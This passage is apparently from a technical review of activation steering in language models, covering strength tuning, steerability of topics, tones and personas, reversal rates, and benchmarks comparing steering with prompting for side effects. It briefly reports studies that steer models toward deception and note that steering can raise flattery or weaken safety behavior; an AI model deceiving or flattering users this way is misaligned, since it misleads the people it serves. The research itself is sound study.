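The difference arises because the program computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Since the lowest harmonic mean above 0 is 1.0, an average of 0.44 means that at least 56 percent of the answers got a 0 on one or more scores. Louapre mentions elsewhere that about 20 percent of prompts have a zero score, but that figure can't describe this version and probably refers to one of the improved versions below.

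Some answers worked, but more than half left out the Tower, ignored the question or were incoherent, so a slightly awkward answer with a modest mention of the Tower was not typical. We would expect this if a strength of 8.5 is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. For someone who plans to use a steered model, the share of answers with a zero score is therefore more informative than the three averages.

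The difference between steering and prompting is far too large to be due to chance. Louapre calculates that with 400 answers per method, a difference of about 14 percent of the standard deviation is statistically significant. By the same formula, a sweep with 50 prompts can reliably detect only differences of at least about 39 percent of the standard deviation. The harmonic mean curve was very noisy, so a strength of 8.5 may not be better than 8 or 9.

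### What the improvements added

Louapre next tried clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 at every token. The Tower appeared more often, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than addition on Gemma models. Nobody has established whether the results differ because of the model, the concept or something else.

Louapre suggests that clamping might help by keeping the feature from rising too high when earlier text has already activated it, or by counteracting other features that suppress the Tower. The second idea came from answers like "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not."

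If Louapre clamped the feature the way Templeton and colleagues did, the first reason, that clamping prevents overshooting, seems more likely. Clamping would then add less than the full 8.5 wherever the feature is already active, and never more than 8.5, so it is hard to see how it would overcome suppression. But if clamping helped by preventing overshooting, we might expect better fluency too, and Louapre reports only that fluency did not suffer.

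Louapre then changed how the program picks tokens. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 made unlikely tokens rarer, and a repetition penalty of 1.1 reduced the logits of tokens that had already appeared. Together, these changes improved fluency and instruction following without reducing mentions of the Tower. Louapre made both changes at once, so how much each contributed is unclear.

The penalty reduces repetition but leaves the hidden states as distorted as before, so repetition becomes a less reliable warning sign. Wu and colleagues did not use one in AxBench because they did not think it resembled normal use. If a penalty is used, the comparison with a prompted model is fair only if both models have the same penalty and temperature.

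Finally, Louapre steered several features at once. Llama's published dictionaries contained 19 features that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, spread over seven layers, and Louapre kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. With only ten strengths per feature, there would be 100 million combinations to test. Louapre instead used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination. Where the harmonic mean was 0 and gave no guidance, the search also used a penalty based on repetition and on how improbable the answer was under the unsteered model.

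Using two or eight features brought only a marginal gain. Fluency and instruction following improved, but the concept score fell slightly. The features may be redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same texts. The search may also have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy. Either way, it makes sense to start by clamping one well-chosen feature and to add more only when simpler changes stop helping.

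### Steps for another model or concept

The following procedure combines Louapre's method with the two-step rule that Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose, which is to find the point of breakdown and then search below it.

1. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set, and don't look at the test set until the end. The best of many noisy scores is partly lucky, so the winning strength will usually do worse on new prompts. With few prompts, one can follow Jørgensen and Hansen, who repeatedly chose the strength on three quarters of their 20 prompts and scored it on the rest.
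2. Scale the steering vector to a size of 1 and measure the typical size of the hidden states at the chosen layer.
3. Try about ten strengths between zero and that typical size. Use the repetition score and a keyword search to find where the concept appears and where the text breaks down. If nothing useful appears at any strength, try another layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a vector at layer 22 of a small Gemma model moved Big Ben to "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13, in the middle of the model, had no effect.
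4. Search the promising range in smaller steps, with at least 50 varied prompts and a judge for the three scores. Compute the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging, and count the answers with a zero. Read some of them too, because the judge may miss indirect mentions.
5. Choose the strength with the best harmonic mean, subject to a minimum fluency score. Then try clamping, and after that a lower temperature and a mild repetition penalty, changing one thing at a time.
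6. Fix all the settings and run the test set once. Run the unsteered model on the same prompts with a plain written instruction and the same temperature and penalty.

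## Which topics, tones and entities can be steered

A steering strength that works for the Eiffel Tower in one model is of little help in choosing a strength for other targets. Several studies have compared many attributes under the same conditions, and their results vary widely by attribute, by prompt and by how the researchers measured success.

### Summaries with a chosen topic, tone or reading level

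In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on summaries of messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, the vectors came from 100 contrast pairs written by another language model. For each of 50 news topics, the researchers contrasted a description of the topic with descriptions of the other 49.

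The smallest Llama, with 1 billion weights, gave these results on news articles when the aim was more of the topic, a positive tone or simpler language:

| Summary | Topic score | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | School grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Prompted for the attribute | 0.16 | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Steered at strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Steered at strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

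At a strength of 1, steering did about as well as prompting, though slightly worse on sentiment. At a strength of 2, it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment, but it undid some of the simplification in the readability test. Prompting also made the language more complex than steering did, reaching grade level 15.2 compared with 14.3 for the strongest steering in this comparison.

The topic score averages four measures, and more than half of the increase at strength 2 comes from one of them, a statistical estimate of how much of the summary belongs to the topic. All four depend on the words in the summary, so repeating topic words can raise them. The target also seems to have been the article's main topic, so the result shows that steering can emphasize something already in the text, which is easier than finding a business angle in a football report.

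The advantage over prompting disappeared in larger models, where the two methods were about equally strong. Larger models follow instructions better, so replacing a prompt with a vector makes sense mainly for small ones. Toxicity hardly changed in any model until the steering was strong enough to ruin the text, probably because safety training counteracts it.

### Invented facts first, then repetition

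As the strength increased, the summaries failed in two stages. First, the model invented facts that suited the attribute. In one article, the airline Finnair had to correct its claim that it did not fly over Ukraine, after a Malaysian airliner was shot down there. The unsteered summary from the smallest Llama mentioned the criticism and the apology. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, the summary read that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

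In the second stage, the text turned into repeated words associated with the attribute. Toxicity steering, for example, ended in a single swear word printed over and over.

Braun and colleagues counted by hand how many times 25 summaries per setting contradicted the source. For the smallest Llama, the count rose from 4 without steering to 9 when steered toward positive sentiment and 10 toward negative, both at a strength of 1.5. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it rose from 1 to 4 with positive steering and 3 with negative. Steering the smallest model toward complex language raised the count from 4 to 7. They conclude that steering sentiment is riskier than steering readability, which makes sense, since making a summary of bad news cheerful means changing its content, while simplifying it only requires different wording. But with 25 summaries per setting, a difference between 10 and 7 could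 easily be chance.

The first stage matters more in practice because it is harder to notice. A repetition score or perplexity check would catch the string of swear words, but the Finnair summary is fluent and on topic, so finding the problem requires comparing the summary with the article.

Low strengths avoided most of this. When the researchers steered toward simple language at a strength of 0.5, an automated judge's simplicity score rose from 0.80 to 0.94, while its score for faithfulness to the source fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. At a strength of 2, the faithfulness score fell to 0.69.

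Steering combined with prompting gave the best results, partly because adding an instruction allows a weaker vector, which can stay below the range where the model starts inventing facts. With Gemma 12B, an instruction plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction, whereas the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. Above a strength of 1, however, steering toward a topic damaged the summaries more with the instruction than without it.

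The researchers also tried leaving out the vector at any token whose hidden state was already further in the vector's direction than that of the average positive example. This damaged the text less but also weakened the attribute.

### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared a wider range of targets. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in five categories, using a difference of means at layer 15. Each vector came from five prompts that encouraged the behavior and five that discouraged it, all combined with the same 20 questions. A language model then judged how strongly the answers showed the behavior, on a scale from 0 to 100:

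| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | A pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, formatting, was uneven. Steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

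Even where steering matched prompting, the answers were probably worse. Across all behaviors, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. An answer can score well for extraversion without addressing the user's question.

Bas and Novak explain the differences between categories by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. In their view, a vector can change how a model speaks, for example by making it more anxious or flattering, but it can't supply the facts needed to speak as Marie Curie, such as her discovery of radium.

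Several results don't fit this explanation. Llama already contained the facts, since the same model scored 89.1 when a prompt asked it to be a public figure, so this kind of vector must fail to bring them up. Other internal changes can do so. The token that Sastre and Rosá trained on an article about the Eiffel Tower let a model answer questions about the Tower, and Golden Gate Claude mentioned that drivers pay a toll.

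The categories also rank differently in the study's own test of different steering strengths. Archetypes and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behavior peaked lower and faded sooner. If playing a pirate takes knowledge that steering cannot provide, pirates should not score higher than extraversion. The order may have reversed because the two comparisons used different strengths. Public figures did worst in both, so their position is the only part of the ranking we can rely on.

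Capital letters are another problem for the explanation, because writing in capitals requires no facts about the world. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths, and had a language model label about 1.4 million answers. An answer succeeded if it showed the concept and still addressed the prompt. With a difference of means, the success rates were:

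| Kind of concept | Example | Qwen3 1.7B (%) | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Contains emojis | 10.3 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Type of content | Asks a clarifying question | 24.1 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Persona, topic or overall approach | Mentions machine learning | 23.1 | 27.0 | 19.5 |

These rates seem to include results from steering strengths that were far too low or too high, so they are useful for comparing the rows but not for estimating what a well-tuned vector can do.

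A different explanation would fit more of these results. A constant vector pushes every token in the same direction, which suits attributes that look much the same throughout an answer, such as anxiety or a pirate's vocabulary. But speaking as Curie requires different facts in different sentences, and writing in capitals requires a different unusual token at each step. This is a conjecture, and the low average for archetypes counts against it, but it would explain why it is easier to make a model mention a named entity than impersonate one. A direct test would be to ask a model steered toward Curie factual questions about her life, instead of judging how much it sounds like her.

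### Prompts on which a vector works backwards

Averages can hide prompts where steering does the opposite of what is intended. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs and that, for some concepts, accidental biases explained much of the variation. If most of the positive examples happened to have the answer "A", for instance, the vector might partly represent the letter A. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

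In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun, who led the summary study, measured how common reversals are. Braun tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and attitudes. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and a vector for short-sightedness should make the model favor the 10 dollars.

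Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across question sets, and at 50 percent a vector is as likely to lower the probability of the intended answer as to raise it. A drop from 40 to 35 percent counts as a reversal even if the model's choice stays the same. Even such small drops conflict with the simple formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering shifts the log odds by the same amount for every prompt.

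When contrast pairs disagree, averaging their differences can reverse the effect of steering on some prompts. Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 0), (3, 0) and (−2, 1). Their average is about (1.3, 0.3), which points in nearly the same direction as the first two. For a prompt that resembles the third pair, adding this average moves the hidden state away from the attribute, which lies in a roughly opposite direction.

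Braun rewrote the examples in seven formats, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples, but 29 to 43 percent of answers still moved the wrong way, and no format was clearly best. Vectors for the same behavior could point in very different directions depending on the format, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but work about equally well. This suggests that many reversals come from how the model represents the behavior and not from poor examples. Anyone testing a vector should therefore measure how many answers move the wrong way as well as the average gain.

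### Predicting success from the examples

Knowing in advance whether a vector will be reliable would save a lot of work. Braun's thesis tests two measures that might predict this using only the hidden states already recorded to build the vector.

The first is directional agreement. For each contrast pair i, let δᵢ be the positive state minus the negative state. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector v:

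agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (δᵢ·v) / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 0 means the pairs have hardly any direction in common. The earlier toy example had positive states (2, 1) and (4, 1) and negative states (1, 3) and (1, 1). The differences are (1, −2) and (3, 0), and v is (2, −1). The cosine similarities are 0.80 and 0.89, so the agreement is about 0.85.

The second measure is separability, which shows how little the positive and negative states overlap along v. One takes the dot product of every state with v and compares the two groups of numbers:

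d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

In the toy example, the positive states give 3 and 7, and the negative states give −1 and 1. The means are 5 and 0 and the variances are 4 and 1, so d′ is 5/√2.5, or about 3.2. If the variances were 40 and 10, d′ would be only 1, and the two groups would overlap heavily.

Across the 36 sets of questions, higher values of both measures went with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The larger effects may be partly due to vector length, because differences that agree don't cancel out when averaged, and the longer vector they produce pushes harder at the same strength. Vector length can't explain why there were fewer reversals.

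The measures are only comparable between vectors made from the same kind of examples. Adding an instruction to the examples greatly raised directional agreement, presumably because every pair then contained the same instruction, but it didn't make the vectors steer better.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

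SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive states + total variance of negative states)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the hidden state. In the toy example it is 1 for each group, so the ratio is 5/2, or 2.5. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, measured as the change in the model's preference between two answers per unit of steering strength. Directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

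To find out why, they created artificial hidden states with a known attribute direction and added noise to them. The ratio was high mainly when the difference of means was close to the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A low ratio therefore suggests that the examples have not isolated the attribute.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the steered answers showed the behavior. They conclude that such statistics can't predict whether steering will succeed.

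The two findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the raw gap between the two groups without dividing it by the spread within each group. In their tests with a vegan persona, adding examples made this gap smaller but improved the steering, which suggests that the raw gap is a poor measure. But in Braun's data, the behaviors that were easiest to steer also tended to have larger raw gaps, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

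The studies also differ in how they measured steering, and this difference is probably more important. Both studies with positive results used multiple-choice questions and measured the shift between two possible answers, while Bas and Novak had a judge score open-ended text. A vector can reliably raise the probability of one answer letter and still fail to produce a convincing paragraph. For someone who wants to steer writing, low agreement or separability is a reason to recheck the examples, but a vector with high values still needs to be tested on real output.

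### Signs of failure in the first few words

Another approach is to predict from the first few tokens whether steering will work. Fan and colleagues generate up to six tokens with steering, then run the same tokens through the model without it. Since the text is identical, any difference between the hidden states must come from the steering vector. They measure the size of this difference and how closely it follows the vector's direction, at several layers and tokens. A set of decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the full answer will show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent.

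For vectors made by difference of means, the predictions had a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on concepts from the training data and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each of the three outcomes, and a perfect score is 1. The method recognized 87 to 93 percent of the answers that would become incoherent, but it mistook 20 to 37 percent of successful answers for ones with too little steering.

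More than three quarters of the predictive information came from the first two tokens. This fits Zhu and Zhu's evidence that steering only the start of an answer can control much of what follows.

The predictions reduce the computation needed to choose a strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues ranked all the strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. This found a working strength about 98 percent as often as trying every one, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. The method needs a large set of labeled answers for training, and all three models were small. For a single vector in a single model, an ordinary search over strengths is probably easier.

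### Steering topic, tone and style together

A business newsletter might need a topic, a cheerful tone and an informal style at once. Adding a vector for each is the obvious method, but the three vectors can interfere with each other.

Suppose the direction for a topic is (1, 0), the direction for a tone is (0.6, 0.8), and each attribute appears once the dot product of the hidden state with its direction reaches 2. Starting from (0, 0), either vector alone needs a strength of 2. Adding both at that strength gives the state (3.2, 1.6), where both dot products are 3.2, so the model is steered too strongly toward both attributes. Strengths of 1.25 would have been enough. If the tone direction is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, adding either vector lowers the dot product with the other. Adding both at 2 then gives dot products of only 0.8, and reaching 2 takes a strength of 5 for each vector, which may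 make the text incoherent.

In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate the steering strengths separately for each input. They train a classifier to recognize each attribute in the model's hidden states and use the classifier's weights as the steering vector. They then compute the smallest total strength at which every classifier reaches its target probability. An attribute that is already present gets no steering unless the other vectors would weaken it.

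In a test on Llama 2 7B, raising the strength of a sports topic while holding the settings for formality and positive sentiment fixed made the text more about sports and left the other two attributes roughly level. The comparison method added vectors made from single pairs of prompts at fixed strengths. With it, the amount of sports content hardly changed, while formality and sentiment varied considerably. This is a weak baseline because vectors from one pair are unreliable even when used alone, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from calculating the strengths.

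Their examples also show how crudely a topic vector can work. A model steered toward sports sensibly described a stadium when asked to introduce a building. But when asked how to make a bomb, it refused and also warned against making "any other dangerous sports equipment".

How much two attributes interfere depends on the pair. In the summaries Braun and colleagues generated, steering toward toxicity made the tone more negative, but steering toward a negative tone didn't make the text toxic. Topic, sentiment and readability had little effect on each other until the steering was strong enough to damage the text.

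Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, steered sentiment, topic and style in diffusion language models. These models start with a corrupted or blank text and revise all positions over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. They found sparse autoencoder features for each attribute and measured how well each feature separated the two kinds of text, with the same formula as d′. Topic features separated them two to three times as strongly as sentiment features. Steering both at equal strength would therefore produce too much of the topic and too little of the sentiment.

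To correct this, they find the strength that each attribute needs on its own and scale down the attributes that need less. If topic needs a strength of 2 and sentiment needs 6, topic gets a third of the common strength. Text quality improved or stayed about the same in 12 of 16 tests, but the attributes became 10 to 12 points weaker in two of the four models.

Timing also mattered. In one model, the topic was half formed after the first 2 percent of the revision steps, and sentiment after 23 percent. Steering each attribute mainly while it was forming reduced the largest unwanted change in other attributes from 57 to 33 points in that model. This technique doesn't carry over directly to models that write from left to right, because they have no revision steps. The imbalance between topic and sentiment might still carry over, and tuning each attribute separately first is enough to check for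 it.

The two larger models also allow a comparison with prompting. The figures below are averages over the four possible combinations of two or three attributes:

| Model | Method | Attribute score (%) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Unsteered | 35.1 | 3.56 |
| LLaDA 8B | Prompting | 57.0 | 3.19 |
| LLaDA 8B | Difference of means | 48.1 | 3.48 |
| LLaDA 8B | Features with timing | 76.5 | 2.75 |
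| DREAM 7B | Unsteered | 30.8 | 3.75 |
| DREAM 7B | Prompting | 53.5 | 3.41 |
| DREAM 7B | Difference of means | 84.7 | 2.23 |
| DREAM 7B | Features with timing | 95.8 | 1.34 |

The feature method clearly produced the strongest attributes, but its fluency scores with DREAM suggest that this success has little value, because a classifier can detect sports, a positive tone and informality even in text that hardly anyone would want to read. The trade-off is more reasonable for LLaDA, where the method's attribute score was almost 20 points higher than prompting's and its fluency score about half a point lower.

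## Testing a steered model for side effects and against prompting

A steered model can show its target attributes strongly and still write badly, as DREAM did. Judging one properly therefore requires comparing it with the same model without steering, to see what else has changed, and with a prompted model, to see whether a written instruction would have worked better.

### AxBench: steering, prompting and fine-tuning in one test

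AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, was the first large benchmark to compare prompting, fine-tuning and the main steering methods on the same test. For each of 500 concepts, Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights answer everyday instructions. A judge model rates every answer, using the harmonic mean that Louapre later adopted. The benchmark uses half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

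| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is a borderline case because it learns a small change to the hidden states and leaves the original weights frozen. Counting it as steering shrinks the gap between prompting and the best steering method by more than half.

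The score for sparse autoencoder features is probably too low, because Jørgensen and Hansen did much better with better-matched features. They also found evidence that a dictionary can steer well even if it doesn't limit each hidden state to very few active features.

The only side effects AxBench checks for are less relevant answers and less fluent text. A steered model could pass both checks even if steering had made it worse at arithmetic.

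### SteerScope: eleven kinds of side effect

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, released in October 2026, to catch such changes. It compares 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on 500 concepts and the same two sizes of Gemma 2. One of its 15 measures is the concept score from AxBench, and eleven are side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, math, and instructions that a program can check
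- belief in common misconceptions
- two measures of social bias
- the handling of harmful requests and of harmless ones

The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

To compare methods, Yang and colleagues average the eleven side effects:

composite = (1/11) Σⱼ (unsteered scoreⱼ − steered scoreⱼ) / rangeⱼ

The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a 0 to 2 scale, it contributes 0.2 to the sum. If nothing else changes, the composite is only 0.018, even though readers would notice the difference. A composite of 0.1 therefore means a lot of damage on some measures or moderate damage on many.

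In both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The table shows part of the evidence, from English prompts and 50 concepts that can appear in ordinary prose. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, on scales of 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
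|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR applies Heyman and Vandeputte's gated method at every layer. In the 2B model, it raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance score by 0.48, while prompting raised concept by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Steering with the difference of means did worse than prompting on every measure, raising concept by 0.31 and lowering relevance by 0.27. For each point of relevance lost, prompting gained 8.6 points of concept, A-PSR 2.7 and the difference of means 1.2.

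A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting does, so prompting isn't better outright. A-PSR also scores higher on the harmonic mean that AxBench uses, with a gain of 0.95 in the 2B model compared with 0.84 for prompting. Over the full set of concepts, A-PSR had concept gains of 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Whether those side effects are acceptable depends on how much someone needs the concept to be expressed more strongly.

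Yang and colleagues chose each steering method's strength on the same English prompts they used for the scores. This probably favored steering slightly, because prompting has no strength to choose.

They also checked whether the result depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method beat prompting on both concept and side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, this happened in fewer than 0.2 percent of draws for either model. When the draws put nearly all the weight on a few side effects, it happened in 11 percent for the smaller model and 8 percent for the larger. A deployer who cares about only one or two side effects should therefore look at those scores directly.

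Some weak vectors had a helpful side effect, making the 2B model more accurate on general knowledge questions. Reversing the vectors removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the direction of the vectors and not merely from disturbing the model.

### The same vector in another language

Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them on the same questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as before, but the answers got worse, which a test for the concept alone would have missed. With difference-of-means vectors, the 2B model's loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

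They summarize the effect as retention, the harmonic-mean gain in the other languages divided by the gain in English. In the 2B model, prompting retained all its gain, A-PSR retained 92 percent, and the difference of means retained 46 percent. In the 9B model, prompting retained 95 percent, A-PSR 96 percent, and the difference of means 88 percent. The problem may therefore be smaller in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

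### What small models and automatic judges leave unsettled

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and its 2B and 9B versions are both much smaller than the models behind current chat products. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, larger model size helped prompting catch up with steering, but steering can also improve with size. A-PSR lost less than half as much relevance in the 9B model as in the 2B model.

For every method that uses a single layer, Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model and 48 percent of the way through the larger one. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore be an effect of depth, and a method that does badly at layer 20 might do better at another layer.

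Another source of doubt is the judge, which in both benchmarks is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. To check its scores, Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered answers. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one more human rater, but human raters agree only moderately on this task.

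Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of answers, so they are unlikely to explain the large gaps between methods. A consistent bias wouldn't cancel. For example, if the judge gives credit for a keyword but misses an indirect reference, it will favor methods that repeat keywords.

A judge that agrees with human raters on one task may also not agree with them on another. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters on answers that should correct a user's mistake. The judge's macro-F1 was only 0.56, too low for them to rely on it. Newer models may judge better. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge and doesn't tell it which method produced each answer, which at least stops it from favoring a method. Rating a sample by hand is still the only way to know whether a judge works for a particular attribute.

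### The case for steering as an adjustable control

Even if prompting gives the better trade-off, one can adjust a steering vector's strength in small steps, which Yang and colleagues consider steering's main remaining advantage. Prompts can express degree too, but less precisely. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet five instructions on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, then counted its answers to multiple-choice questions on the same issue.

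| Instruction | Anti-abortion answers (%) | Anti-immigration answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support for abortion rights or immigration | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| General support | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Mixed or balanced view | 46.5 | 24.2 |
| General opposition or caution | 83.0 | 51.9 |
| Strong opposition | 68.1 | 55.2 |

The instructions produced roughly three distinct results. Telling the model to support abortion "strongly" or "generally" had nearly the same effect, and telling it to oppose abortion strongly produced fewer anti-abortion answers than telling it to oppose abortion generally. Someone who wanted 65 percent of the answers to take one side would have had to find the wording by trial and error.

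Steering strength also needs tuning, because its effect is uneven and eventually reverses as the strength increases. But strength is a single number, so a program can search for a good value.

Yang and colleagues also argue that steering can express a concept more strongly than prompting can. The 9B results weaken this argument. One prompt, which told the model to include the concept even where it made no sense, raised expression by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR did. But it lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. In that model, the best argument for A-PSR is that it could express the concept very strongly and still answer the question.

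### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) mainly tested whether steering with sparse autoencoder features could reduce social bias in the model behind Golden Gate Claude, and the prompts about abortion and immigration were a side experiment. For the main study, the researchers chose 29 features related to subjects such as gender, age and political ideology, and tried nine strengths between −20 and 20.

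Steering strengths from −5 to 5 had little effect on the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions, but strengths outside this range reduced it sharply. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers, and a test on medical research questions gave a similar range. The numbers apply only to this model and this way of scaling features. Still, when features from the same dictionary share a range, one search can set the limits for many of them.

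Within that range, the model's answers changed in ways that didn't show up in its accuracy. The appendix gives an example with a feature for awareness of gender bias. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, the steered model wrote "she answered politely" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it changed the subject to the number of men in elementary teaching, and its writing became ungrammatical.

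Moving the feature's strength from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent, even though the feature's label suggests that turning it up should reduce bias. It also raised the age bias score by 13 percent, although the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age. The researchers had chosen features by the texts that activate them, and they conclude that those texts are an unreliable guide to what a feature does to the output.

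Political features had similar side effects. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, whereas a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 4. A feature for political neutrality moved anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, which looks like success if 50 percent counts as neutral, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points.

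Turning up either of two other features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple Perspectives", tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, as the researchers had hoped. "Multiple Perspectives" did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

Prompting can cause such spillover too. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to support abortion rights in general terms, it gave anti-immigration answers 16 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when they told it to oppose abortion in general terms. People who oppose either abortion or immigration often oppose both, and a model trained on their writing could easily learn the connection. A fair comparison of steering and prompting therefore has to measure the side effects of both.

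Anthropic drew only ten answers per question, so small changes in these figures may be noise. The vector acted on both the user's question and the answer, so it might have changed how the model interpreted the question.

### Political views and other behavior in SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for this kind of spillover across 18 datasets, using five steering methods and three main models. Their targets included fewer hallucinations, meaning claims that are unsupported or contradict the text provided, and less social bias. For each target, they measured how much everything else moved:

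side effects = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

Squaring makes increases and decreases both count. If one score rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.2, this formula gives 0.2, whereas the SteerScope composite gives 0. The composite suits someone who only wants to avoid damage, but the squared version is better for detecting changes when people don't agree which direction is good, such as a shift in political opinion.

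Steering models against hallucination shifted their political answers by as much as 28 percent to the left in one case and 25 percent to the right in another. Steering against contradictions of the supplied text moved Gemma 2 to the left and Llama 3.1 to the right. A company that steers a model to stick to its sources could therefore change the model's political slant without noticing.

Reasoning barely changed, with average side effects below 2 percent for every target. Social behaviors, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, changed much more. This fits Anthropic's experience with general knowledge questions, so a good result on a reasoning or knowledge test is weak evidence that steering has not changed the model's other behavior. Steering toward a harmless attribute can also weaken a model's safety behavior, so any evaluation before release should include standard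 safety tests.

Side effects also depend on how the steering vector is computed. Siu and colleagues tested two kinds of vector in Llama, and both reduced unsupported claims. The difference-of-means vector made the model contradict its source text more often, while a vector along the main direction of variation in the hidden states made it do so less often.

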